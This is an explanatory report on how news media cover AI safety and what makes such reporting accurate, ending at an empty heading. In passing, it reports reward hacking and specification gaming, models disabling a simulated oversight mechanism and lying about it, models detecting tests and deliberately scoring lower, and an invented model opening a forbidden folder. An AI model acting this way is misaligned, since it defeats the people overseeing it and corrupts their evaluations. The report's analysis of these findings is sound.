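# How general-audience journalism reports AI safety, and what makes the reporting accurate

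## What does a reporter have to explain about AI safety?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how developers, users and governments can prevent it. Its findings usually appear first in research papers and company documents. General-audience journalism reports some of them to people without technical training, through newspapers, magazines and broadcasters. It covers subjects such as AI systems that cheat or break rules, AI help with biological weapons, and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A reporter covering any of these has to explain several ideas that are new to most readers, often in one sentence each.

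### Training on a score

Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model is a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software measures the model's output against an objective and shifts the weights slightly so that later outputs do better, over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, describes a second stage in which developers refine the model through reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they do not. The reward is a number that guides how the weights are adjusted.

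The number only stands in for what the developers want. For example, a developer may train a model to predict the next word in a text while hoping for a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. Those two aims partly overlap.

A much-repeated example of the gap comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The company was training agents, programs that choose actions in an environment, to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent stayed in a lagoon, turning in a wide circle and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly,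 ran into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Researchers use the term specification gaming when an AI system satisfies the literal goal or score it was given in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples and attributed them to how designers had specified the task rather than to a fault in the learning algorithm. They also noted that a stronger algorithm is more likely to find an intricate solution that nobody had in mind. Such solutions are sometimes welcome, as when AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played a move that surprised human experts in its match against Lee Sedol.

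Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the system exploits the signal used to train or score it. The boat race fits both terms, as does a robot arm in a collection of examples by Krakovna and colleagues. The arm's designers wanted it to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. A simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground exploited an error in the simulated physics, so it belongs under the wider term, specification gaming. Bengio and colleagues cite an example involving chatbots, an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

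### Uplift and its comparison group

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available, such as an internet search. It is a difference between two numbers:

uplift = success rate with the AI system − success rate without it

Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a chatbot's help. The uplift is 2 percentage points if 28 of 100 similar novices manage it with a search engine alone, and 25 points if only 5 do. "Three in ten novices succeeded with AI" is true in both cases, but readers learn almost nothing from it about the danger. The groups also have to be alike, or the chatbot group may do better only because its members are better at biology.

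Many of the striking figures about AI and biology do not measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person can do. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The test scored the model's answers, not what a novice could do with them at a laboratory bench, which also depends on equipment, materials and manual skill.

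### Superintelligence as forecast and argument

No one has observed a superintelligence, so reporters have no findings about one, only arguments and forecasts that give a date or probability for a future event. The worry that people might lose control of machines is an old one, raised by Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing.

A reporter can explain the parts of the modern argument separately. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. Laboratory results provide evidence about the first two. Drawing on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in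 relevant areas. Claims about later progress are forecasts, as is any line that extends a chart past its last data point, however smooth the curve. For progress up to 2030, the survey presents scenarios ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

### Evaluations and system cards

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, often under artificial conditions. When developers release a model, they report the test results and safety measures in a system card, which some companies call a model card. Much of the news about rule-breaking and biological risk starts with these documents. Two of the testers' habits look strange to outsiders.

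Testers often remove a model's safeguards before testing it. With safeguards, the model may refuse a question about growing a dangerous virus, and the refusal doesn't show how good the answer would have been. Testers need to know because users can sometimes get around safeguards by rephrasing a request, and because safeguards are easier to remove from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Results from tests without safeguards therefore show what the model is capable of, which may be far from what a member of the public would get from the finished product.

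Testers also build artificial scenarios, because they want to find dangers before they occur. In biology, staging the real event may be illegal, so researchers use harmless substitutes such as culturing low-risk bacteria. To test behaviour, they invent a situation and observe how the model responds. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done. The experiment shows that such behaviour can occur under those instructions, but it doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

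Reporters have to take the same care with reassuring results. Some models can tell a test from real use. During evaluations, o3's written reasoning included remarks that the task might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

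### Five kinds of claim status

Claim status is whether the thing reported happened in the world, happened in a test, was simulated, was imagined or is forecast. An example of each:

- **Happened in the world:** AI systems have produced fabricated legal citations that caused real harm.
- **Happened in a test:** o3 outperformed most virology experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols.
- **Simulated:** models switched off an oversight mechanism that existed only inside the experiment.
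- **Imagined:** a very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value, a hypothetical case from Krakovna and colleagues.
- **Forecast:** the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate.

The distinction between a test and a simulation causes the most trouble. The model actually answered the questions in the virology test. Its output in the oversight experiment was also real, but there was no working oversight for it to defeat.

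Even reference works can mislabel an experiment as a failure of deployed AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has an entry for the boat race and classes its timing as "post-deployment", although OpenAI had run the game as part of an internal benchmark. Anyone who counts the entries in that category to show how often deployed AI fails will include a video-game experiment.

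### From finding to headline

A finding usually passes through several texts before it reaches the public: the paper or system card, a press release or company announcement, the news story, the headline and the social media post. Each is shorter than the last and has a different writer or purpose.

The best measurements of how claims change from paper to press release to news story come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. The researchers counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. Between 33% and 40% of the releases contained exaggeration, depending on the type of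 claim. When a release overstated a cause, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. For claims that overstated what animal research showed about humans, the figures were 86% and 10%. Few releases included caveats, and when a release left them out, the news stories usually did too.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study on releases from 2014 and 2015. The pattern held for causes (82% against 16%) and for animal research (72% against 9%), but not for advice to readers, where they came to doubt their definition of exaggeration. Both studies were observational, so they don't prove that the wording of the releases caused the wording of the news. But the gap is very large, and institutions and the researchers who approve their releases bear a good part of the responsibility.

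Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage either. Both British studies found no significant difference in coverage between exaggerated and accurate releases, although a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues discuss found that exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Sumner and colleagues studied releases from 2011. Of those with a caveat on a causal claim, 69% got coverage, compared with 51% of those without one, but the numbers were small. Press officers who cut caveats for fear of losing coverage have little evidence that caveats reduce it.

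The percentages may not transfer to AI, and one difference probably makes matters worse. Researchers in the health studies could check each press release against a peer-reviewed paper, but an AI company often writes both the system card and the announcement, and no outside reviewer has approved either.

The oversight experiment shows which details can be lost before research reaches readers. A full account includes the conditions (a laboratory setting, a simulated mechanism, the instruction to succeed "at all costs"), the caveat that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use, and ideally a comparison with what the models do without that instruction. An announcement leads with the result and may leave the caveat to a linked document. Journalists then select from the announcement. Computing researchers interviewed for *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) described journalists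 who took certain statements from a press release and ignored others. The comparison is easily lost at this stage because it takes a sentence to explain and rarely makes a good quotation. News stories also put their main claim first, so any conditions they include tend to appear lower down. A headline such as "AI disables its own oversight" leaves little room to mention that the mechanism was simulated.

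Many people read only the headline. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had not clicked on about 75% of the links they forwarded. Researchers also post their own threads and summaries, which they increasingly draft with language models. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that people often read these texts without the paper, so one missing caveat or misleading comparison can shape how they see the work.

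Leaving out facts can make a story more reassuring as well as more frightening. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against weapons-related misuse. Its tests had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant danger threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. A story will reassure readers if it reports only the lack of definitive evidence, and alarm them if it reports only that the company could not rule out the danger. Which fact a reporter stresses depends on the story's frame, the angle that selects the facts to emphasise and the kind of problem to present. OpenAI used two frames in its account of the boat race, calling the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game and then treating it as a sign of a general engineering problem.

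### Why this is harder than most science reporting

Science reporters can normally ask an independent laboratory whether a result holds up, but this is harder in AI safety because much of the evidence is held by the companies whose products are in question. Developers keep much of the information about their training data, the safety problems that came up and the results of internal tests private, partly for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets and security. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outside groups cannot easily repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

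Some evidence would be dangerous to print. A detailed account of how an AI system helped someone with a step towards a biological weapon could help the next person, and publishing it might breach national security law or an international treaty. Governments classify some of the relevant data. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators report biological and chemical results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. A reporter may therefore have a company's conclusion but no way to check it. Published results also go out of date quickly. Several early uplift studies were outdated soon after publication because the models had improved.

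*NLP Meets the World* (2025), a set of recommendations for language-technology researchers who speak to the news media, lists cognitive terms among the main difficulties because researchers themselves disagree about what it means for a model to "reason" or "understand".

The experts a reporter would call disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI and go extinct as a result. Some consider this plausible. Others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A story that quotes one person from each side shows that experts disagree but not why. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

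## What makes a news story about AI safety accurate?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), two computer scientists at Princeton University, listed common ways in which news stories about AI mislead. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* names each fault, explains why it matters and quotes a published story as an example. They analysed over 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, as they explain in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They did not report how often each fault occurred, so an editor can use the list to look for problems but not to estimate how common they are.

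### The four groups of pitfalls

Four of the pitfalls are false comparisons between AI and people. CNN, for example, used a picture of a humanoid robot to illustrate an article about software that finds patterns in financial data. Such pictures give readers the impression that AI has a body.

Six pitfalls are claims that are exaggerated, wrong or impossible to check. For example, in 2019 The New York Times ran a feature about Bakpax, a product for marking schoolwork. The reporter wrote that studies had shown machine-learning systems improving students' performance more than conventional classes do, and even more than human tutors do. The study cited did not mention machine learning.

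Two pitfalls come from relying on sources with something to sell. A Financial Times article about Sciolink, a product for supervising exams remotely, quoted almost nobody except the product's creators.

The last six are mostly about limitations that a reporter leaves out, plays down or puts near the end. CNN reported in 2019 that AI might diagnose disease as well as medical specialists. The study it was reporting on had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert told CNN that these poor standards were the real story, but CNN put the quotation at the end of the article.

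### Using the checklist on reports of danger

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote mainly against hype about the benefits of AI products. But hype is any claim about what a technology can do that exceeds the evidence, so it can also concern dangers. Much of the checklist applies to both. One of its examples is a Bloomberg story that reported a crime-prediction algorithm's "90% accuracy" without explaining what the figure meant. Readers also need to know what the figure means when a reporter writes that a model broke its rules in 6% of tests.

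The advice about limitations also applies to stories about dangerous test results, where the limitations are often reassuring. For instance, the testers may have removed the safeguards. A reporter who omits such a limitation makes the danger look larger, whereas omitting a product's limitations usually makes the product look better.

Sources' self-interest is also less predictable. The checklist warns that quoting only a company's staff makes a story too optimistic. But a developer may also benefit when its product sounds powerful enough to be dangerous, and a campaign group may benefit from public worry.

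The checklist lacks questions about the size of a danger. Columbia Journalism Review's *Risk Reporting 101* supplies two, which are who faces the hazard and at what dose. Regulators limit mercury because studies have linked it to small cognitive impairments in the fetus when pregnant women eat a lot of fish containing it, but reporters often don't mention that the risk is mainly to this group. In a story about AI and biology, a reporter can ask whether the model helps novices or only trained biologists, and whether the public can use the version the testers examined.

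AI as Normal Technology also includes the complaint that narratives about AI wiping out humanity overshadow current problems such as bias. This complaint is about how much attention extinction gets and doesn't bear on whether a particular story about it is accurate.

The first pitfall on the list is now outdated. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is an error to describe AI systems as "taking actions independent of human supervision", or to imply that they may soon be able to. Their example was a sentence in the Bakpax feature about AI starting to take over tasks such as grading. The objection was fair in that case, because teachers did much of the work that kept the system running.

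By 2026, however, developers were selling AI agents that take a goal from a user and carry out many steps, such as searching the web, writing a program and running it, without a person approving each one. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files at the ninetieth step, when nobody had ordered the deletion or was watching. A reporter who followed the rule literally would have to leave that out, although it may be the most important fact in the story.

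Under a narrower rule, reporters would not describe a system as more independent than it was. They can state who set the goal, what the agent had permission to do, which steps ran without review and whether anyone could have stopped it. These details also show the company's role, and Kapoor and Narayanan want journalists to hold developers accountable for their design choices. The Associated Press has guidance on a separate question, whether a reporter should write that the agent "wanted" to delete the files.

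### Asking sources and scientists to find the errors

Researchers have to decide what counts as accurate before they can measure how often stories are wrong. Robert Bond, in an essay for Soroka's *Measuring Media Accuracy* (2023), describes accurate coverage as consistent with the best available facts at the time. His example is a story reporting that "scientists believe there is life on Pluto". The story would be technically true if the reporter had found two such scientists, but it would mislead readers who weren't told that many others disagree. The same problem arises when a reporter writes that "experts" fear or dismiss a danger from AI.

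The oldest way to measure a news story's accuracy is to send the published story to its sources and ask them to mark the errors. Mitchell Charnley did this in 1936 with 1,000 articles from three American newspapers, and 46% contained errors. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) used a similar method and compared the results with an earlier American survey. Sources found at least one factual error in 60% of the Swiss stories and 48% of the American ones. The Italian figure was 52%, but only 15% of the Italian sources replied. Most errors were fairly minor, averaging 2.5 in Switzerland and 2.8 in the United States on a severity scale from 1 to 7.

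Sources also objected to stories that were technically correct but misleading. They considered 21% of the Swiss stories and 18% of the American ones sensationalised, and 5% of the Swiss stories and 11% of the American ones understated. In both countries, they complained most often that essential information was missing. When sources explained the errors, they most often blamed the reporter's failure to understand the subject.

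Scientists tend to be harsher about stories on their own research. Chang's 2013 report for Taiwan's National Science Council, *新聞媒體如何建構科學真實* ("How the news media construct scientific reality"), reviewed earlier surveys. In one survey of science stories in 20 newspapers in 1972, only 8.8% of the scientists rated the story about their research free of errors. In another, of nine Texas newspapers, 29.4% did. Singer's *A Question of Accuracy* (1990) covered newspaper and television reports that drew on published research into hazards, and Chang gives the share without any error as 7.1%.

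These figures are very low partly because the researchers counted omissions as errors. About a third of the scientists in the 1972 survey complained that the reporter had left out information about the research methods. A study that defined errors more narrowly, described in Dolgin's *The media monitor*, had a much more favourable result. Timothy Caulfield of the University of Alberta and a team of coders compared 627 newspaper articles with the 111 genetics papers they reported, looking for technical errors and exaggerated claims. They found far fewer than Caulfield had expected after years of hearing scientists complain.

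Some scores called "accuracy" measure completeness. *Media Reporting of Neuroscience Depends on Timing, Topic and Newspaper Type* scored 1,080 newspaper articles on four criteria, and the average article met about one of them. The criteria included whether the article mentioned the research technique, explained it and cited the journal. An article can omit all of these and still get every stated fact right.

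Sources can also be poor judges of stories about themselves. Porlezza and colleagues cite research showing that sources criticise a story less when they know the reporter personally, and that reporters often dispute the errors sources identify. In AI safety stories, the source is often the company whose model misbehaved, and its staff might mark a fair but damaging description as an error.

### Independent reviewers in health news

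At HealthNewsReview.org, an American project, two or three independent reviewers with training in medical evidence judged each story about a treatment, test, product or procedure against ten criteria. *Addressing tensions when popular media and evidence-based care collide* (Schwitzer, 2013) reported the results for 1,854 stories by leading American news organisations. The percentages leave out stories to which a criterion did not apply.

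| What the reviewers looked for | Satisfactory stories |
|---|---|
| Discussion of costs | 30% |
| Benefits in adequate numbers | 34% |
| Harms explained and in adequate numbers | 35% |
| A grasp of the quality of the evidence | 39% |
| Comparison with existing alternatives | 43% |
| Independent sources and conflicts of interest | 55% |
| Availability of the treatment or product | 76% |
| No disease-mongering | 78% |
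| True novelty | 78% |
| No sole or heavy reliance on a news release | 92% |

Several criteria would work for AI safety stories with little change. Reviewers were likely to mark a story down if it described a benefit as a relative change, such as "cuts the risk by half", without giving the underlying rates. A reporter who writes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task should also give those rates. The criterion on alternatives corresponds to the comparison group in an uplift study.

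But the scores depend on judgement. Before the project began, two reviewers rated a trial sample of 30 stories, and their average agreement was 74%, according to *Automatic Identification of Information Quality Metrics in Health News Stories*. The criteria can also be a problem. *Quality of information in news media reports about the effects of health interventions* reviewed 44 studies of health news and concluded that some of their criteria made no sense. Even so, many of the studies found the same faults in news stories, including failing to mention harms, alternatives and conflicts of interest.

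### Press releases and a test of their wording

In their 2014 study of British university research, Sumner and colleagues rated the main statements in each story on a seven-point scale, rather than asking for a general opinion of the story. This let them judge whether a causal claim went further than the original paper. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" was fairly low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" was higher, and "increases cancer risk" was at the top. Two coders independently rated about a fifth of the stories and about a quarter of the papers and press releases, and agreed 91% of the time.

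When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% after other releases. The odds of exaggeration, meaning the share of stories that exaggerate divided by the share that do not, were about 20 times higher after an exaggerated release. Because the sample was small, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 8 and 51. The link was weaker for advice to readers, which was exaggerated in 58% of stories after an exaggerated release and 17% after others.

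The method measures how faithful a story is to the paper, and papers can be wrong. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged that many papers already contain exaggeration. A reporter who summarises a system card faithfully can likewise repeat the developer's mistakes.

The study was correlational, so the link between releases and news may have another explanation. Press officers and journalists may be drawn to exaggerate the same papers, even if the journalists never read the release. The study therefore can't show whether more careful releases would lead to more careful news.

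Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to find out with a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 draft releases. The researchers assigned each draft at random to one of four groups:

- They suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation.
- They inserted a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.
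- They did both.
- They suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories and checked the wording.

The effect was small. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested matching wording for the release, and 52% when they had not. Nearly all of this gain came from the group that received both changes, at 62%. The main claims in the stories improved from 60% to 62%, which could easily be chance. Explicit statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested them for the release and 10% when they had not, a difference that could also be chance.

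One reason is that many press offices had already become more careful and others rejected the suggestions, so the releases in the different groups ended up similar. When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by their final wording, news headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the release's headline did and 32% if it didn't. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of news stories if the release had one and in under 1% if it didn't. But this comparison ignores the random assignment, so it is correlational again. The wording of a release probably does influence the news, but there is little randomised evidence for this.

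Careful wording did not measurably reduce how often press releases got coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested wording that matched the evidence. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that overstated causal claims became less common after the 2014 study, though the timing alone does not show that the study caused the change.

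### Why tone is no substitute

None of these studies scored stories about AI safety, so they don't show how often such stories contain factual errors. The error rates for health or genetics news can't be used as an estimate.

Content analyses of AI coverage, in which researchers classify stories by features such as topic and tone, cannot establish whether the stories are accurate. A researcher can tell from the text alone how much worry a story expresses, but needs evidence from outside the story to judge whether that worry is justified.

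News coverage of unemployment can be checked against official figures. In *Measuring Media Accuracy*, Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted sentences on six American television networks that suggested rising or falling unemployment between 1999 and 2020. They then compared the monthly balance of the two with changes in the official unemployment rate. CNN and the three broadcast networks followed the official rate more closely than Fox and MSNBC did. The researchers needed the official figures to judge whether gloomy coverage was accurate, because it was accurate when unemployment was rising but not when it was falling.

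There is no official measure of the danger from AI, so an expert would have to check each story against the research behind it and judge whether that research was sound. A frightening report of a serious finding might be more accurate than a calm one, so a story is alarmist only if it presents a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence it cites supports, although not everyone uses the word that way. Judging a story by its tone can even obscure its basic meaning. The headlines "AI could help terrorists make a virus" and "Study finds no sign that AI could help terrorists make a virus" contain the same alarming words but make opposing claims.

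### Seven tests for a story

The following tests are this report's own, drawn from the checklist, the health-news criteria and the press-release studies. Nobody has validated them on a sample of stories, and they don't replace ordinary checks of names, dates and quotations.

1. Claim status. Did the event happen in the world, in a test or in a simulation, or did someone imagine or forecast it? A mistake here usually makes the whole story false.

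2. Conditions. What instructions, tools and safeguards did the model have? Readers need to know about any condition that an ordinary user would not encounter.

3. Denominator and comparison. How many attempts were there, and what happened with the alternative? The Open Notebook's *What Are the Odds* (2016) gives the example of a study in which women with migraines were 40% more likely to develop multiple sclerosis. If the rate among other women were 5 in 1,000, a number chosen only for illustration, the rate among women with migraines would be 7 in 1,000.

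4. Degree of certainty. Do the verbs fit the evidence? "Did" suits an observed result and "may" suits a possibility. "Will" is rarely justified for a forecast. Reassuring words such as "safe" and "cannot" need evidence too.

5. The source's interest. Who ran the test, who benefits from the result, and has anyone without a stake examined it? The AI researcher Abeba Birhane, whom Princeton CITP quotes in a notice about a later reporting guide co-written by Kapoor, complains that reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer has told them.

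6. Match of headline and text. Would someone who read only the headline believe something that the article contradicts? A sub-editor often writes the headline, so the reporter may have had no say in it. In the surveys that Porlezza and colleagues compared, sources considered 27% of Swiss headlines and 15% of American ones inaccurate.

7. Correction. Once the outlet learned of an error, did it fix the story and tell readers what had been wrong? Slate reported on an American study by Scott Maier in which sources found factual errors in 1,220 newspaper stories. The newspapers corrected 23 of them. A lack of corrections is therefore poor evidence that a newspaper makes few mistakes.

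### An invented example: 12 runs in 200

In an invented example, a developer tests a new model in a simulated office. The testers ask it to prepare a budget and tell it in writing not to open the payroll folder, which contains made-up records. They switch off the safeguard software that would block access to the folder. The model opens the folder anyway in 12 of 200 runs, compared with 8 of 200 for the previous model under the same conditions. The developer publishes no results with the safeguard software on, but a spokesperson says the product is safe for office work.

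Five headlines for this story, from accurate to false:

| Headline | Verdict | Tests that catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| AI model broke a rule in 12 of 200 simulated runs with safeguards off | Accurate | None |
| AI model broke a rule in its maker's tests | True but incomplete | Conditions; denominator |
| New AI model 50% more likely to break rules | Misleading | Denominator and comparison; certainty |
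| New AI model is safe for office work, tests show | Unsupported | Conditions; certainty; source's interest |
| AI model defeats safeguards and raids payroll records | False | Claim status; conditions |

The article should supply the details that the accurate headline leaves out. A rate of 12 in 200 is 6%, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would be about 3.5% to 10%. The reporter should also include the previous model's result and say that nobody outside the company knows how often the finished product breaks the rule.

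The second headline contains no errors, but readers might think the model broke the rule most of the time, or with its normal safeguards in place. An editor short of space could use it if the first sentence or two of the article gave the missing details.

The arithmetic behind the third headline is correct, since 6% is one and a half times 4%. But the difference is only two percentage points, or four runs in 200. Two models equally likely to break the rule would often differ by that much by chance. The headline also extends a result about one rule in one simulated office to rules in general.

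The fourth headline is too reassuring. The tests did not cover the product with its safeguards on, so they can't show that it is safe. A reporter who wants to use that claim should attribute it to the spokesperson and ask for the missing results.

The last headline is false because the model had no safeguards to defeat and no real payroll records to raid. An editor might put it above an otherwise careful article that mentions the simulation in the eighth paragraph. The article would be accurate, but it would fail the test of matching headline and text, and most people who saw the headline on social media would never read the explanation. If the outlet changes the headline the next day, it should also add a note explaining that the events took place in a simulation with the safeguards off.

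Even the accurate version may need a correction later. If the developer discovers that its scoring software miscounted and the model opened the folder in only 9 runs, the outlet should change the number and tell readers why, even though the reporter did nothing wrong by printing 12.

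## Where do the stories come from, and who pays for the reporting?

Reporters rarely witness the events in an AI safety story. They depend on sources such as companies, government institutes and campaign groups, which differ in what they know and what they gain from coverage.

### The suppliers

AI companies supply the announcements and system cards, and they know the most about their own systems. Coverage can bring them customers, investors and influence over new laws. Some critics say that even the companies' warnings are a form of marketing.

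Companies also brief reporters privately and sometimes offer one outlet an exclusive. In a briefing, reporters can question the people who ran the tests. But the company chooses whom to invite, and a reporter who wants to be invited again has a reason to be less critical of it.

Government institutes and independent evaluators test models they did not build. They know how their tests went, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. They have no model to sell, though evidence of danger can help them argue for a bigger budget. Some outside testers work for the developer. Anthropic, for example, has engaged six security firms to check the software flaws its models report.

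Campaign groups follow legislation and lobbying closely, but they usually know no more about an unreleased model than reporters do. Coverage helps them raise money and win support for the laws they want.

Departing employees can describe things a company has not published, but they may know little beyond their own team's work. Non-disclosure agreements can also keep them quiet. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post from early 2025 by an employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, credits Vox with exposing such agreements at OpenAI, which the company then changed. Coverage draws attention to former employees' warnings, as it did for Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. It may also help them promote a new employer or pursue a grievance.

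### Who gets quoted

The best-known count of sources in AI coverage, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other initiatives from industry. About 33% of the sources came from industry and 17% from universities. Industry sources, most of them chief executives or other senior managers, outnumbered government sources by six to one. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

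One of these figures, 33%, changed meaning in the press release. The researchers' later publications give it as the share of sources who came from industry, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) gives it as the share of articles "based on industry sources".

The study suggests that companies set much of the agenda for AI coverage before chatbots became popular. The articles covered AI of every kind, including AI in smartphones and running shoes, so the study doesn't show who supplies stories about AI safety.

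Reporters often turn to university researchers for an independent view, but many of the researchers they choose also have ties to companies. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 follow-up from the Reuters Institute, counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned the most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the United States, 150 in each country. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the specialists in each country had no mentions.

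Companies may get their researchers into the news through large publicity departments. But they also hire academics who are already prominent, which may explain the coverage instead. The study can't separate the two explanations.

The same study's interviews with British technology journalists showed how a few names can spread. Some said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, while others strongly denied it. Several were under pressure to meet traffic targets. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material, including quotations, from other outlets' articles. Once one outlet has quoted a researcher, others can reuse the quotation, along with any mistake in it, without calling anybody.

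Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, one of the researchers behind the 2018 count, later reviewed the evidence in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He concluded that industry tends to lead the coverage and that reporters often take its claims at face value. A Canadian team had similarly found few critical voices in that country's established news outlets. Nielsen notes that most of these studies predate the boom in coverage of generative AI, so they are weak evidence about who gets quoted in 2026.

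More recent criticism comes from people who follow the coverage closely but haven't measured it systematically. In Straight Arrow News' 2026 article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute said that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He said they concentrate on big model releases and underestimate the effects that AI already has. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, said that reporters seldom go back to find out whether a product worked or whether people used it. By the time anyone could answer those questions, newsrooms have usually moved on to the next release.

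### One story from announcement to follow-up: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good case for comparing early coverage with later checks because it concerned computer security, where outsiders can check more than they can in biology. If a company says its model has found a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can check whether the flaw exists.

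About two weeks before the announcement, a badly configured publishing system exposed a blog post about the model, and Fortune (2026) reported it first.

Anthropic published the official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April. It said the model had found thousands of high-severity software flaws that attackers could use, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use it to find and fix flaws, and more than 40 other organisations would get access. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay.

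Reporters could not check the claim of "thousands" that day. Anthropic described a few flaws that programmers had already fixed, but publishing the others would have helped attackers. For many of those, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a hidden text. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered the text since April. Until then, readers cannot use the code to judge how serious the flaw is or whether it exists.

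Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), a story from the first day, quoted only people from Anthropic: the chief executive, the head of the team that looks for dangers in its models, and an unnamed official. Axios asked two government agencies for comment, but neither had replied by publication.

Some of the numbers also needed more explanation. Axios wrote that the model could find "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities, without saying whom it was quoting, whereas the announcement said the model had found thousands. Both could be true, since the model might be able to find more than it had found so far. Axios also reported that the model had reproduced vulnerabilities and written working attacks at the first attempt in 83.1% of cases, but didn't say how many cases there were. And it counted the eleven partners among the 40 or so organisations with access, although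 Anthropic had listed them separately.

The story did include useful context. Axios reported that Anthropic's previous model had found about 500 unknown flaws, and that other companies might have similar models within six to 18 months. It also acknowledged that people had "widely hyped" Mythos after earlier reports by Axios and others.

Other outlets made clear that they were reporting a company's claim. The New York Times used the headline *Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity 'Reckoning'* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported a warning that the model "may be capable of powering cyberattacks". Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) also attributed the claim, but its headline was blunter than the announcement, in which Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before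 a wider release. Readers can see from the attribution whose claim it is, but they still need someone else to find out whether it is true.

### What independent checking added

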